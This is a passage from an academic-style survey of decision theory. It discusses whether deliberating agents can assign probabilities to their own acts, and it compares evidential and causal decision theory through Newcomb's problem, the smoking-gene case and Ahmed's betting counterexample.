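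The ban also rules out probabilities for everything else that depends on the act. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), the philosopher Alan Hájek, who opposes the ban, imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. He knows that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he assigned to her being worried would also be his probability of going, so under the ban he can assign neither.

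Elliott calls such costs severe, mainly because they conflict with conditionalisation, the rule that on learning something, a person should replace her old probabilities with her old probabilities conditional on what she has learned. Suppose that at six o'clock the student hasn't yet thought about the evening and puts her chance of passing at 0.55. At seven she starts to deliberate, and under the ban she no longer has a probability of passing. At eight she decides to study, and her probability of passing is 0.8. Conditioning her six o'clock probabilities on "I study" would also have given 0.8, but conditionalisation doesn't allow her to lose the 0.55 at seven, when she had learned nothing.

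This is particularly awkward for one argument, based on Savage's theorem, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In the theorem, only events have probabilities, but Elliott points out that people also have degrees of belief about their acts and the outcomes, such as whether they will eat dinner tomorrow. A defender could say that people have no such beliefs while deliberating. According to Elliott, this saves one principle of Bayesian theory only by giving up another, conditionalisation.

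Elliott also doubts that Spohn's formula applies to ordinary people, whose degrees of belief probably don't obey the laws of probability. An actual student might be 0.55 confident of passing without having any particular degree of confidence that she will study. Elliott's point is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants a theory of how a rational student would think.

*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) answers the complaint about vanishing probabilities with the example of a detective called Marple. Until lunch she is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she doesn't yet have a new figure. Any agent who takes time to revise her beliefs will have gaps like this, and Liu and Price think deliberation is one example.

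The comparison shows that a temporary gap needn't be a serious problem. But Marple still has evidence to think through, and the student at seven o'clock has none. Marple's gap would also disappear if she could think instantly, whereas Spohn's ban is supposed to hold however fast the agent thinks. Liu and Price acknowledge both differences and offer a further reason for the gap in deliberation.

### Levi's version of the ban

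Isaac Levi gave the view its best-known slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) starts from the weak thesis that, while the student is choosing between studying and skipping, she must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of rules it out. The strong thesis is that she should assign no probability to either act.

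He argues from one to the other using a bet on the better act. Suppose the student can buy a ticket that pays 10 if she studies. If the price is 9.99, buying it and studying is worth 1 + 10 − 9.99 = 1.01, which is more than the 1 she gets from studying without it. Buying is better at any price below 10, so her betting rate, the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she must be certain that she will study. But then skipping isn't a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it isn't one of her options.

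This happens in every decision, because the best act always has a betting rate of 1. If several acts are equally good, the rate is 1 for a bet that the agent will do one of them. The only available options would then always be the ones a theory recommends, so the theory would never rule out an available option. Levi calls such a theory vacuous, and he avoids this result by denying that the agent assigns probabilities to her options.

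Levi complains that Rabinowicz misstates the weak thesis and misdescribes the case for the strong one. In Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis, an agent never gives an option a probability of 0 or 1. Levi thinks this is too strong, because something with probability 0 can still be a serious possibility. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability is 1 that the proportion of heads approaches one half, but it still might not. He adds that the agent can be quite certain she will do one of the acts she is choosing among.

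Levi largely accepts Rabinowicz's wording of the strong thesis. His more important complaint is that Rabinowicz misdescribes how Levi and Spohn defend it. Rabinowicz takes them to argue that an agent who has betting rates for her own acts contradicts herself, but Levi denies that either of them says this. The student can assign probabilities to studying and skipping without inconsistency. Levi thinks these probabilities are useless unless she calculates expected values with them, and that doing so makes the theory of choice vacuous. His ban is therefore advice about what to use probabilities for, and someone who doesn't mind a vacuous theory could reject it.

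Rabinowicz objects that the student might not want a ticket that costs as much as it pays. If she had the slightest doubt that she would study, she could only lose by buying it. Levi replies that "buy the ticket and study" is one of her options, and that calling it an option assumes that she will carry it out if she chooses it. Rabinowicz also holds that her betting rate for studying should be the price she would pay for the ticket on its own, not together with studying. Levi answers that in this case she isn't deciding whether to study, so deliberation doesn't prevent her from having a probability for it.

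Levi seems right about the example as he sets it up, but his reply shows how little a betting rate of 1 has to do with belief. The student would pay 9.99 for the ticket because she can make sure of winning. She could have the same betting rate even if she had skipped on nine of the last ten evenings and had not yet made up her mind about this one. Levi says he always intended the argument to depend on treating betting rates as probabilities, an assumption Rabinowicz rejects. They still disagree about whether a probability that doesn't set betting rates is worth having.

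The answer also matters in game theory. The economist Robert Aumann argued that rational players of a game will reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response given what it indicates about the others' choices. His argument assumes that the players share a probability distribution over everyone's choices, including their own. If Levi is right, players can't have such a distribution while they are still deliberating.

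### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce agrees with Spohn that act probabilities play no part in showing which act is best. He thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he holds that act probabilities are needed to explain how a decision leads to an act, and concludes that deliberation "mandates" prediction rather than crowding it out.

Liu and Price set out Joyce's argument in their paper on Ramsey. For a student to see studying as under her control, she must believe that deciding to study would make her study, and that deciding to skip it would make her skip it. Once she finishes deliberating, she believes she has decided to study, and this belief helps cause her to open the book. Joyce's account therefore requires her to have a probability for "I decide to study". Since she is sure she will do what she decides, she also has a probability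 for "I study".

One worry is that the student seems free to believe whatever she likes, since she can go from expecting to skip to being sure that she will study without learning anything new about the world. Joyce, following David Velleman, answers that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. If believing that she will study leads her to study, the belief provides its own evidence. As she comes to see studying as better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and her growing confidence is a good reason to expect it. Joyce concludes that a free agent may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do.

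One part of this argument isn't compelling, because the student can be certain that she will study if she decides to without assigning any probability to deciding to, as long as conditional probabilities don't have to be ratios of unconditional ones. Ramsey thought they didn't. The rest of the argument depends on whether the state that leads her to open the book is a belief. Spohn would call it an intention, and would say she can predict that she will study only after she has formed it.

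Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and his opponents disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts an intention as a special kind of belief that doesn't have to fit earlier evidence. Ramsey and Levi use "belief" only for states that must fit the evidence, so they don't count intentions as beliefs. Both sides agree that the student settles whether she will study by deciding, not by examining her past behaviour.

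This seems right about Joyce and Levi, but the choice of words matters. If the student's half-formed intention counts as a 0.5 degree of belief that she will study, she can combine it with her 0.8 and 0.3 and be 0.55 confident of passing while still deciding. Otherwise, she has no opinion about whether she will pass. Someone who agrees with Elliott about the drawback of the ban therefore has a reason to prefer Joyce's vocabulary.

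### Seeing oneself as a bookmaker would

Hájek sorts the arguments for the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts into four groups, about agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and rejects them all. Levi's argument, the one about vacuity, relies on the betting argument because it works only if the student's betting rate is her probability. Someone who accepts Rabinowicz's point about bets can therefore reject both.

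Hájek argues that the ban itself causes a problem for decision theory. The usual definition of P(pass | study) is a ratio with P(study) as the denominator, so if P(study) doesn't exist, neither does the ratio, and Jeffrey's formula can't give studying a value. This objection works only against someone who accepts the usual definition. Spohn's preferred model treats the 0.8 as primitive, and Liu and Price list Hájek himself among the philosophers who have argued for taking conditional probabilities as basic.

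Some philosophers argue that an agent who predicts her own choice stops treating it as up to her. Hájek replies that a bookmaker can assign a probability to an agent's choice without denying that she is free, so she should be able to do the same, and she is even better placed to do it because she knows more about her own wishes.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that this overlooks a difference between the agent and the bookmaker. Her example, taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her as on a dedicated runner who has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. But the aspiring marathoner can decide to keep training, while the runner can't decide to win the lottery. If the aspiring marathoner bets against herself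 as the bookmaker would, she treats something that is up to her as a matter of luck, and may bring about her own failure. The bookmaker ignores this difference too, but that does no harm because the bookmaker isn't deciding whether to train.

Vavova thinks the would-be runner should still consider her record, because evidence of likely failure helps people to plan. A smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try to do it alone, at a stressful time, and fail. To plan with such evidence, people must have some attitude towards it. Vavova therefore holds that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out, and sketches two ways to represent this without leaving gaps in a person's probabilities. Someone might be more confident of succeeding than her record suggests, on the ground that success is up to her. Or she might accept the 30% figure but hold it less firmly than she would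 the odds of a lottery.

The first proposal seems unreasonable. Every resolution in the would-be runner's record was also up to her, and she kept only 30% of them. If everyone with such a record raised their confidence to 60%, they would succeed only about half as often as they expected. The second proposal avoids this problem, but it leaves unclear how holding the figure less firmly should change what she does.

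In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler treat the problem as one of coherence. Someone who decides to run a race and also gives herself an 80% chance of doing so seems to hold both that she is going to run and that she may well not. They answer that these two opinions have different sources. When she forecasts an election, she is trying to match a fact that doesn't depend on her reasoning, but when she decides to run the race, her reasoning is supposed to make its conclusion true. The conclusion therefore doesn't need the same support from evidence. Evidence instead affects how she carries out the decision. Knowing that she may lose heart, she might join a training group and watch films about runners in the week before the race.

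They also admit that the 20% remains. Someone who does a long calculation correctly, but has good evidence that she often makes mistakes, doesn't know that her answer is right. Similarly, a runner's decision to run may be perfectly rational without her knowing that she will run.

Spohn's distinction between present and future acts removes much of the difficulty. The runner can register and join the training group today, and she needs no probability for either act. Whether she is still training in three months depends on later decisions, and the ban allows her to assign probabilities to those. Marušić and Schwenkler might object that she has then decided only to start training, when she wanted to decide to run the race. But treating her later decisions separately lets her use the 80% in planning without pretending that she has no say in them.

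### The transparency of one's own mind

The part of the ban that Liu and Price defend rests on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by looking at the weather, not at your own mind. Moran thinks the same is true of acts. Someone who is deciding answers "Will I study tonight?" by asking "Is studying the thing to do?"

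Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks the guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. After the guest's predictions have been wrong for a week, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. The second question now seems to repeat the first. The guest could treat it as a request for a forecast only by thinking about himself as he would about another guest.

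Liu and Price accept that a phone in the guest's pocket could predict his order from his past breakfasts. If the guest and his phone together count as one agent, that agent has a probability for its own act. But Liu and Price use "agent" for whatever takes responsibility for the order, and the phone doesn't. They also let the guest keep a record of what he expected before deliberating, and form a provisional expectation from his deliberation. They exclude only a prediction that he makes while deciding and bases on evidence about himself.

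This claim is much weaker than Spohn's. It restricts where a deliberator's probabilities may come from but leaves open whether a decision model may contain them. Even the weaker claim seems to describe what people normally do rather than what they must do. A student who has put off revision every night this week can interrupt her deliberation to notice the pattern, and doing so would often be sensible. Perhaps she stops deliberating for a moment, as Liu and Price would say, but she can resume a second later with the new probability in mind.

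Liu and Price illustrate the role of design with two machines that choose at random whether to move left or right. One tosses a coin inside itself and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that, and can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. If deciding takes up all of a person's attention, she is like the second machine. Random choice doesn't require this design, and only the argument from transparency suggests that deliberation is different.

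### Models that include the agent's decision

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) shows how an agent can reason about her own mind while obeying Spohn's ban on assigning probabilities to her own acts. Spohn's models are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has probabilities given its direct causes. In an ordinary model, no arrows lead to acts, because such an arrow would require a probability for the act given its cause, which the ban rules out. The agent's acts are therefore uncaused in her own model, although an observer's model may give them causes.

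Suppose an exam tests only what students learned months ago. Half of all students have a knack for the subject and pass with probability 0.9, while the others pass with probability 0.2. Six in seven students with the knack study the night before, but only one in seven of the others do. An observer who sees a student studying that night puts her chance of passing at 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.2 = 0.8. If she doesn't study, the observer puts it at 1/7 × 0.9 + 6/7 × 0.2 = 0.3.

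The student's own model has no arrow from the knack to studying. Considering whether to study gives her no evidence about whether she has the knack, so her chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 either way, and she should skip. Spohn thinks the ban leads to causal decision theory for this reason, though he notes that the inference also needs a theory of how causes constrain probabilities.

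A reflexive model adds the decision to the diagram, as a state of mind that causes the act. Spohn explains it with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scan at midnight will show whether she has the intention, and she will get the money even if she doesn't drink the toxin.

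The ordinary model contains drinking, feeling ill, the scan and the reward. Drinking comes after the scan and doesn't affect it, so at noon she has every reason not to drink. She can foresee this, so it is hard to see how she could intend to drink.

In the reflexive model, she makes her decision before midnight, and that decision causes both the scan result and what she does at noon. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, being ill is worth −10, and the scan is right 95% of the time. Deciding to drink is worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85, and deciding not to drink is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. She should therefore decide to drink, and then drink.

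In this model, drinking has a probability given each decision, since the decision causes it. But the comparison of 85 with 5 doesn't use a probability for the decision itself. She can therefore reason about how her own mind produces her acts without predicting the choice she is making now. Spohn says that if we leave the decision out of the diagram, an arrow remains from drinking to the scan, although drinking happens later. The arrow reflects the omitted decision, which caused both, and doesn't mean that the future affects the past.

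Spohn's account is weakest at noon, when the scan is over and drinking will only make her ill. He says that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. That secures the money, but it builds into the decision the same commitment that seemed impossible. Someone who thinks a rational agent must be able to reconsider will say that she decides at noon, when the reflexive model gives the same advice as the ordinary one.

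Reflexive models have a more ordinary use in planning. In a later talk, Spohn criticises economists for treating changes in a person's tastes as something she can only predict and work around. She can also judge whether a change would be good, and encourage or resist it. Someone may cultivate a taste for good wine, or try not to acquire a harmful habit. Likewise, in September the student can estimate how likely she is to put off her revision, but she can also decide that she doesn't want to be that sort of student and arrange to revise with a friend.

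### What would settle the question

Spohn's argument from parsimony would fail if a good theory of choice needed a probability for an act the agent is still deciding about. He says he has never seen a decision rule that uses such a probability to determine which act is best. Some theories let the agent's expectations about her choice change as she deliberates, and a later section discusses them.

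A single awkward case is unlikely to settle the matter. Suppose that while the student is deciding whether to study, a friend asks her to book a holiday for the week of the resits. Booking it is worth 2 if she passes and −3 if she fails. Her chance of passing depends on whether she studies, so she seems to need a probability for studying. But she can decide both questions at once:

| Act | Book | Don't book |
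|---|---|---|
| Study | 2 | 1 |
| Skip | −3.5 | −2 |

Studying and booking is best, and the calculation uses no act probability. But if she has to answer her friend before she can decide whether to study, she needs a probability for studying. Booking is then worth 2.5q − 1.5, where q is that probability, so she should book only if q is more than 0.6. Spohn allows this probability because studying is now a later decision. Whenever an act probability is useful, he can say that the agent isn't yet deciding on that act. This makes the ban easy to defend, but it also makes it more a rule for separating one decision from the next than a discovery about what agents can believe.

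The rest of the answer depends on what degrees of belief are for. If they are dispositions to choose, as in Ramsey's theory, the student has none about her present acts. If a model is meant to represent everything she thinks, Elliott's objection is strong, since she surely has some idea of whether she will pass. A model used only to work out what she should do can omit that idea.

Much of Jeffrey's theory would survive if Spohn were right. Acts could still be propositions. Studying and skipping would still be worth 1 and −2, calculated from conditional probabilities that are no longer defined as ratios of unconditional ones, and these values would be the same on every partition. But while the student was deliberating, neither "I pass" nor "I study or I skip" would have a desirability. Bolker's theorem requires preferences among all such propositions, so Jeffrey could no longer use it to derive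 probabilities and desirabilities from preferences. Spohn thought the remaining theory would differ from Fishburn's model only in minor ways, such as letting the student value an act for its own sake.

Levi concludes that the ban makes Jeffrey's theory unacceptable as a logic of decision, while Rabinowicz points out that a version based on conditional probabilities alone would avoid this objection. Spohn and Levi both defend the ban but disagree about what should replace Jeffrey's theory. Spohn thinks the ban leads to causal decision theory. Levi thinks it undermines both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's theory wherever they conflict, and leaves only theories that evaluate an act by the probabilities of its consequences given that act. If the exam tests only what the student learned months ago, the ban alone doesn't determine whether those probabilities are 0.8 for one act and 0.3 for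 the other, or 0.55 for both.

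## Does conditioning on an act measure what it achieves or what it reveals?

If an exam tests only what a student learned months ago, studying tonight may be a sign of talent but can't help her pass. Jeffrey's values of 1 for studying and −2 for skipping correctly measure how pleased she should be to learn that she will do one or the other. Critics object that these values don't measure what she has reason to do.

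Jeffrey's formula weights each state by its probability given the act, which reflects both what the act brings about and what it is a sign of. A proposition's desirability is therefore its news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Joyce likewise defines preference so that someone prefers X to Y if she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is.

This seems harmless for propositions about the weather, which people can learn about but not change. Acts are different because the agent makes them true. Jeffrey thought it made no practical difference whether an agent preferred an act as news or as an act, since she makes the news herself. But the student makes only part of the news, because she makes it true that she studies but not that she has a talent for the subject.

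*Decision Theory* raises the related worry that the agent in Jeffrey's theory seems to assess her options from "a third-person perspective", because only the content of an act distinguishes it from other propositions. An observer predicting the student's result should certainly take her studying into account. It is less obvious that the student should reason about herself this way. The entry adds that this weakness may be "without consequence", which is true as long as the acts that indicate good outcomes also cause them.

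### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which what an act achieves differs from what it reveals, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

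| Act | Million in opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and thinks the predictor is 90% likely to be right whichever act she considers. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works out the desirabilities:

Des(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

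Des(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Evidential decision theory, the rule to choose the act with the highest desirability, therefore recommends taking one box. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability r, taking one box is worth 1,000,000r and taking both is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so taking one box is more desirable whenever r is more than 0.5005.

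Now suppose she gives the million the same probability, p, whichever act she considers. One box is then worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 for every value of p, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty and she can't change that now. The two copies of a program that must each cooperate or defect face the same conflict, with the other copy's choice in place of the prediction.

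*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for taking both boxes that doesn't use the formula. Suppose a friend of the agent has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave her richer. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or contains the million, so the agent can follow the advice without looking at the signal, or even without having such a friend. People deciding under uncertainty usually don't know which act is best in light of all the facts, but this agent does, and evidential decision theory still recommends taking only the opaque box.

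The textbook also considers an agent who can pay $100,000 to avoid finding out what is in the opaque box. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, since even Jeffrey's formula then favours both by $1,000. Refusing to pay is therefore a sign that the box is empty, and its expected value is only $101,000. If she pays and then takes only the opaque box, she can expect $900,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. By Jeffrey's formula she should pay to stay ignorant, assuming that the predictor is just as reliable in this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Nielsen (2024) that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

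Lewis, whose 1981 paper set out one of the main causal theories, called Jeffrey's theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical". He rejected it because he thought it recommended an irrational policy of "managing the news".

### A gene that causes both smoking and cancer

Few people will ever meet a reliable predictor, but acts and illnesses often share a cause. In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers had more cancer, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. They were wrong, since smoking does cause cancer, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks what someone who believed them should do. It gives her these utilities:

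| Act | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of cancer if she smokes and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't, only because smoking would indicate the gene. The desirability of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend that she give up a pleasure she is certain is harmless.

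Suppose that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. If she has the gene, smoking is worth −9 and not smoking −10. If she doesn't have it, smoking is worth 1 and not smoking 0. So she would prefer to smoke if she knew she had the gene, and also if she knew she didn't. Not smoking looks better only because the formula gives having the gene a weight of 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't, although her choice doesn't affect whether she has it.

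This case is less clear than Newcomb's problem because some evidentialists reply that her craving would already reveal the gene, so smoking would add no evidence. If so, her two conditional probabilities should be equal, and both theories recommend smoking.

### The same algebra with a different rule

Neither case shows that acts shouldn't be propositions. The agent in Newcomb's problem should believe that the million is probably there given that she takes one box, and causal theorists accept this. As Huttegger points out, evidential and causal decision theory agree about what an agent's beliefs are like, and differ only in how they evaluate acts.

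Lewis's theory shows how small the formal difference can be. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Lewis defined the value V of any proposition exactly as Jeffrey defined desirability. If the Ks are the dependency hypotheses, the two rules are

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A and K) for evidential decision theory,

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K) for causal decision theory.

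Both sums use the same hypotheses and values. Lewis changed only the weights, replacing the probability of each hypothesis given the act with its unconditional probability.

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. On one of them, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the other, she would get nothing or $1,000. If she thinks them equally likely before she chooses, then

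U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

This restores Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts, but only in its causal form. Her choice has no influence on which hypothesis is true, so she uses the same weights for both acts, as Savage did. The hypotheses still depend probabilistically on her choice, since the favourable one has probability 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both.

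The inner value V(A and K) matters more when results involve chance. Earlier causal theories, such as the one Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, used the probability that a given outcome *would* follow if the agent performed the act. Gallow shows how this can go wrong with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, and both get probability zero. The formula then gives this sure loss a value of zero, the same as declining the bet. Lewis's hypotheses avoid this by specifying only the *chance* of each outcome, and V(A and K) averages the outcomes' values using those chances.

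Despite its name, causal decision theory counts more than an act's effects. If the million is already in the box, someone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, although she did nothing to put the million there. The philosopher Brian Hedden concludes that "counterfactual decision theory" would be a different and better theory, because acts should be judged by how good things would be if the agent performed them. Gallow replies that the main causal theorists already held this view. So "what an act achieves" has to mean how things would turn out if the agent performed it, compared with how they would turn out if she did something else.

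### Joyce's division between desire and choice

Joyce thinks that Jeffrey found the correct theory of rational belief and desire but was wrong to use it as a theory of choice. On this view, the agent in Newcomb's problem should hope to learn that she is about to take one box, because she would then probably be about to become a millionaire, but she should still take both boxes. Jeffrey's desirabilities measure only how much she should hope to learn that she will perform an act, which doesn't settle whether she should perform it.

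To answer the question about choice, she has to suppose the act in a different way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the two kinds of supposition with Nazi Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons. If we suppose that Germany *did* have them in 1944, we conclude that something must have prevented their use, since we know Hitler never used them. When we ask what would have happened if Germany *had* had them, we conclude that he would probably have used them. In the first case we add a fact to what we already believe, and in the second we imagine a change in the world and work out the consequences.

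Conditional probability represents the first kind. For the second, Joyce uses a method of Lewis's called imaging, which takes the probability of each world where the agent doesn't perform the act and moves it to the most similar worlds where she does. Suppose she is equally likely to take one box or both:

| Possibility | Initial probability | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
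| One box, million there | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, opaque box empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, opaque box empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on taking one box discards the bottom two rows and doubles the probabilities in the top two so they add up to 1. Imaging keeps the contents of the opaque box fixed. It moves 0.05 from "both boxes, million there" to "one box, million there", and 0.45 from "both boxes, opaque box empty" to "one box, opaque box empty". Taking one box is then worth 900,000 after conditioning and 500,000 after imaging. Imaging on taking both boxes gives 501,000, which agrees with Lewis's formula.

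Joyce writes P(X || C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C, and allows any method of supposing that meets three conditions. The results must obey the laws of probability, C itself must become certain, and no X may end up less probable than "C and X" was before. Conditioning and imaging both qualify. In the table, for instance, "one box, million there" starts at 0.45 and doesn't fall below that in either column. The value of an act A is then

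Σ P(W || A) · u(W),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds W and u(W) is the utility of each. With conditioning, this is Jeffrey's theory, and with imaging it is causal decision theory.

This gives causal theorists a practical reason to keep Jeffrey's theory. A simpler causal formula, which multiplies the prior probability of each state by the value of the act in that state, gives results that depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Lewis noticed that it can assign every act the same value. Suppose the states in Newcomb's problem are the four amounts the agent might receive. Each amount has a single prior probability and a single value, whatever she does, so with the figures in the table both acts are worth 500,500. Lewis avoided this by allowing only dependency hypotheses as states. Joyce instead calculated the value of each cell with Jeffrey's formula, using imaged probabilities,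 so that every partition gives the same result.

Joyce concludes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective". This is right about the mathematics, but it extends "news" beyond its ordinary meaning. If the agent learned that she was going to take one box, her probability for the million would rise to 0.9. No news would give her the probabilities in the last column of the table.

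The division also rests on the claim that beliefs about what an act would cause can't be analysed as conditional probabilities of propositions that don't mention causes. Joyce says he is making this claim without argument. Jeffrey tried several times to give such an analysis. If one of his attempts succeeded, imaging would no longer be a separate kind of supposition, and the theory of choice might need only the conditional probabilities that Jeffrey started with.

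### What a causal theorist still needs acts for

If causal theorists are right, one might wonder why acts should be propositions at all. Savage's formula also recommends taking both boxes, without imaging, if the states are "million there" and "opaque box empty".

Savage's agent has no degree of belief about what she will do, so she can't have one about whether the predictor is right. The modeller can leave out the predictor's reliability because it makes no difference to the advice. But an agent who believes the predictor is reliable still needs a way to represent that reliability, and so does a causal theorist who wants to explain why the agent should ignore it.

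Lewis's and Joyce's formulas use acts as propositions too. V(A and K) is the value of a conjunction in which the act is one part, and imaging on A requires a set of worlds in which A is true. Neither step uses a probability for the act itself, though such a probability affects Lewis's weights. If q is the agent's probability that she will take one box, her prior probability for the million is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q):

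| Probability of taking one box | Probability of the million | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 180,000 | 181,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 820,000 | 821,000 |

Jeffrey's values stay at 900,000 and 101,000 throughout, so only the causal values depend on what the agent expects herself to do. Yet critics of act probabilities usually direct their objections at Jeffrey's theory.

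The dependence is harmless in this problem because taking both boxes is always better by 1,000. It could matter where neither act is better on every hypothesis. Someone who accepts the 0.9 and 0.1 but refuses to assign probabilities to her acts would then have no weights to put into Lewis's formula. Spohn avoids this difficulty because, in the agent's model, the act provides no evidence about the prediction.

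### The case for evidential decision theory

Evidentialists often begin with the results. If 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group, the outcomes are these:

| Opaque box | People who take one box | People who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Million there | 900 get $1,000,000 | 100 get $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 100 get nothing | 900 get $1,000 |

People who take one box average $900,000, and those who take both average $101,000. If the only aim is to make money, it is hard to see what is irrational about the policy that makes more.

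Causal theorists answer that the people who took one box had better options to start with. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers but didn't become rich by flying business class. Among people whose opaque box holds the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty. So the table supports both sides, depending on whether one compares whole columns or people within each row.

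Causal theorists can also accept part of the evidentialist's view. An agent who expects to face the predictor one day has a causal reason to become the sort of person who takes one box, because her disposition will influence the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal theorists can recommend cultivating that disposition and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. This position is consistent, but it means that a rational person should make herself behave irrationally, which evidentialists can fairly count against it.

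Another advantage of evidential decision theory is its simplicity. It requires no account of causation, which philosophers have found hard to define, and it keeps choice in line with desire. Causal theorists have to say that a rational agent sometimes chooses an act she finds less desirable than another she could have chosen. Joyce accepts this as a consequence of separating choice from desire.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has tried to find cases in which causal decision theory gives advice that even its supporters would reject. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P:

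| Act | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. She is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, so she is certain that taking Bet 1 would mean P is false and she loses $1, while taking Bet 2 would mean P is true and she wins $1. But she can't influence the past, so causal decision theory assigns P the same probability, p, whichever bet she takes. Bet 1 is then worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10, which makes Bet 1 worth $9 more whatever p is, even though she is certain she would lose it.

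This seems more damaging than Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor. There, an agent who takes both boxes may receive $1,001,000. Here, Suzie is certain she can't win the $10 that makes Bet 1 attractive. Savage's theory had a similar difficulty when it required a student to rank outcomes in states that ruled them out. Lewis's formula fails for a related reason, because "Suzie takes Bet 1 and P is true" has probability zero and therefore no desirability. Imaging supplies a value, but only by moving probability to worlds that Suzie is certain are impossible.

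A causal theorist might leave such worlds out. But once Suzie does this, the columns no longer have the same weight for both acts, and it isn't obvious how much of causal decision theory is left. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe growing pressure to give up one of two plausible claims: that rational agents face real choices even when they take determinism seriously, and that rational agents follow causal decision theory.

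Some of Ahmed's other objections concern sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that these objections assume a controversial principle. On a common view, a decision theory evaluates only what the agent can do at once, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational. This reply doesn't answer the objection from Suzie's case, because she makes a single choice.

Foreknowledge raises a different problem. Suppose an agent must decide whether to bet on a fair coin before it lands. The bet wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails. A source she trusts completely has seen the future and tells her that 99% of the people who take this bet will see tails. Based on the coin's chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. By Jeffrey's formula it is worth 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 5 = −4.85, and declining seems sensible.

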